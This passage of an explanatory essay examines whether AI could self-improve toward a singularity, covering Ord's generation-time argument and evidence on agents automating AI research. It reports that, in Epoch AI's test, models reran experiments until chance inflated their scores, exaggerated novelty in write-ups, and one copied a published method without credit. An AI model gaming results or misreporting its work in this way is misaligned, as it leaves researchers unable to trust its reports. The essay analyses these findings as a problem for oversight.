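A then rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. This growth is doubly exponential, but it doesn't produce a singularity, because only finitely many steps occur before any given date and each step adds a finite amount.

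A singularity therefore requires infinitely many trips around the loop in a finite time. Ord calls the length of each trip the generation time and proves that there is a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times have a finite sum.
2. The gains from all the trips have an infinite sum.

If the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year and so on, they add up to two years, so even a constant gain in A per trip would produce a singularity. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, the sum is infinite, and no gain per trip is large enough to produce one.

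A tiny difference in how quickly the generation time shrinks can determine whether A becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord imagines a loop that multiplies A by 2^A on every trip, while the generation time shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of the trip. A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. In another loop, each trip adds only 1/n to A, but the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. There, A becomes infinite after about a hundred times the length of the first trip.

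Generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, is easy to confuse with doubling time. If every round takes a year but brings a larger percentage gain than the one before, the doubling time shrinks toward zero without producing a singularity. So the shorter doubling times METR has found for time horizons don't by themselves show that a singularity is coming.

### How short can the loop get?

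AI research contains many feedback loops, some much faster than others. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, while improving how a company trains its largest models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that connects it to its tools in seconds, but Ord expects such quick improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

Eth and Davidson had also considered this problem, and they suggest that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times more efficient, the company could train the next model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it better. It could repeat this to keep shortening the loop. Ord thinks that every loop would eventually reach some minimum time, which would end any growth toward a singularity. He concludes that superexponential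 growth without a singularity is the usual case.

The proof is sound, and it is hard to believe that anyone could train and test a model in no time. But a minimum generation time can still allow extraordinary growth, so in practice its length matters more than whether the curve ever becomes infinite. Suppose Solomonoff's doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and then stay at 3 months. There is no singularity in year 4, but computing speed still grows about 500-million-fold by year 10.

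Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through these phases:

1. **Human-speed exponential growth.** People do the research, and AI improves at a steady percentage rate.
2. **Superexponential growth.** AI does more and more of the research, the generation time falls, and the growth rate climbs.
3. **Machine-speed exponential growth.** The generation time reaches its minimum, and AI again improves at a steady but much higher percentage rate.
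4. **Plateau.** AI approaches some limit, and growth slows until it levels off.

A hyperbola fitted during the second phase might match the data well and give a definite date at which the curve reaches infinity, but growth would fall below the curve before that date. Afterwards, the record would look like two growth modes with a transition between them.

The third phase depends on each trip around the loop bringing the same percentage gain. If each trip added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear once the generation time stopped falling. The plateau could also come early. Ord lists possible barriers well below the greatest intelligence that physics allows, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data.

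Even unlimited efficiency would not make an AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord warns that ability could level off on tasks that a computer can't check, however much effective compute a company has.

He thinks none of this makes fast progress safe. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

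### How much AI research can AI do?

These models describe what happens once AI does most of the research. Genewein and colleagues write that this automation has only just begun, though AI systems probably already help by producing training data for their successors.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, coding agents at the company completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents were therefore more successful on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, which means the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

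Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's researchers still use agents heavily, and that the highest bills reach $23,000 a day.

The 46% is agents' success rate on the tasks people gave them, not the share of AI research they do. Researchers may have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the figures understate the progress. They may also have learned which tasks agents do well, which would make the figures overstate it. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and how long each task would take a person.

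Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly, research would go less than twice as fast, because the other 54% would take as long as before. For research to go ten times as fast, agents would have to do at least 90% of the work.

People also still do the work that is hardest to divide into tasks. In September, OpenAI said that its staff set research priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or release a system (Fortune, 2026). More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had required a person to step in at least once. Experiments per researcher had reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company's computing power had also grown, so agents may not account for the whole increase. More experiments also do not necessarily produce proportionally more discoveries.

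*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether an AI could carry out a whole research project. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training on text. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper on that method.

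GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch allowed for this. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though their reasoning included the point that this would inflate the results. Their write-ups also exaggerated how new their methods were.

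Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye infer that AI has trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out. They conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", but add that it has improved exceptionally fast over the past year.

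This was a single task, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of research. The comparison was also harsh, because Epoch chose a human idea that had already worked. Most human ideas fail, and a typical researcher with the same computing power might not have matched the published method either. The misleading write-ups are a more worrying problem for automated research, because people would have to check every result, which would limit how fast AI could improve AI.

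AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test using two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer each paper's main question. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors may have favoured their own approach. Still, the outcome fits METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that need judgement.

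No single test can cover the whole of AI research, which Epoch AI has divided into more than sixty tasks. The tests so far also measure only how well AI can replace researchers, the L in Jones's equation, and not how quickly ideas get harder to find or how long each trip around the loop takes. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, both for training models on text and for reinforcement learning. If those times stopped falling, AI could still improve very quickly, but it would no longer be heading for a singularity.
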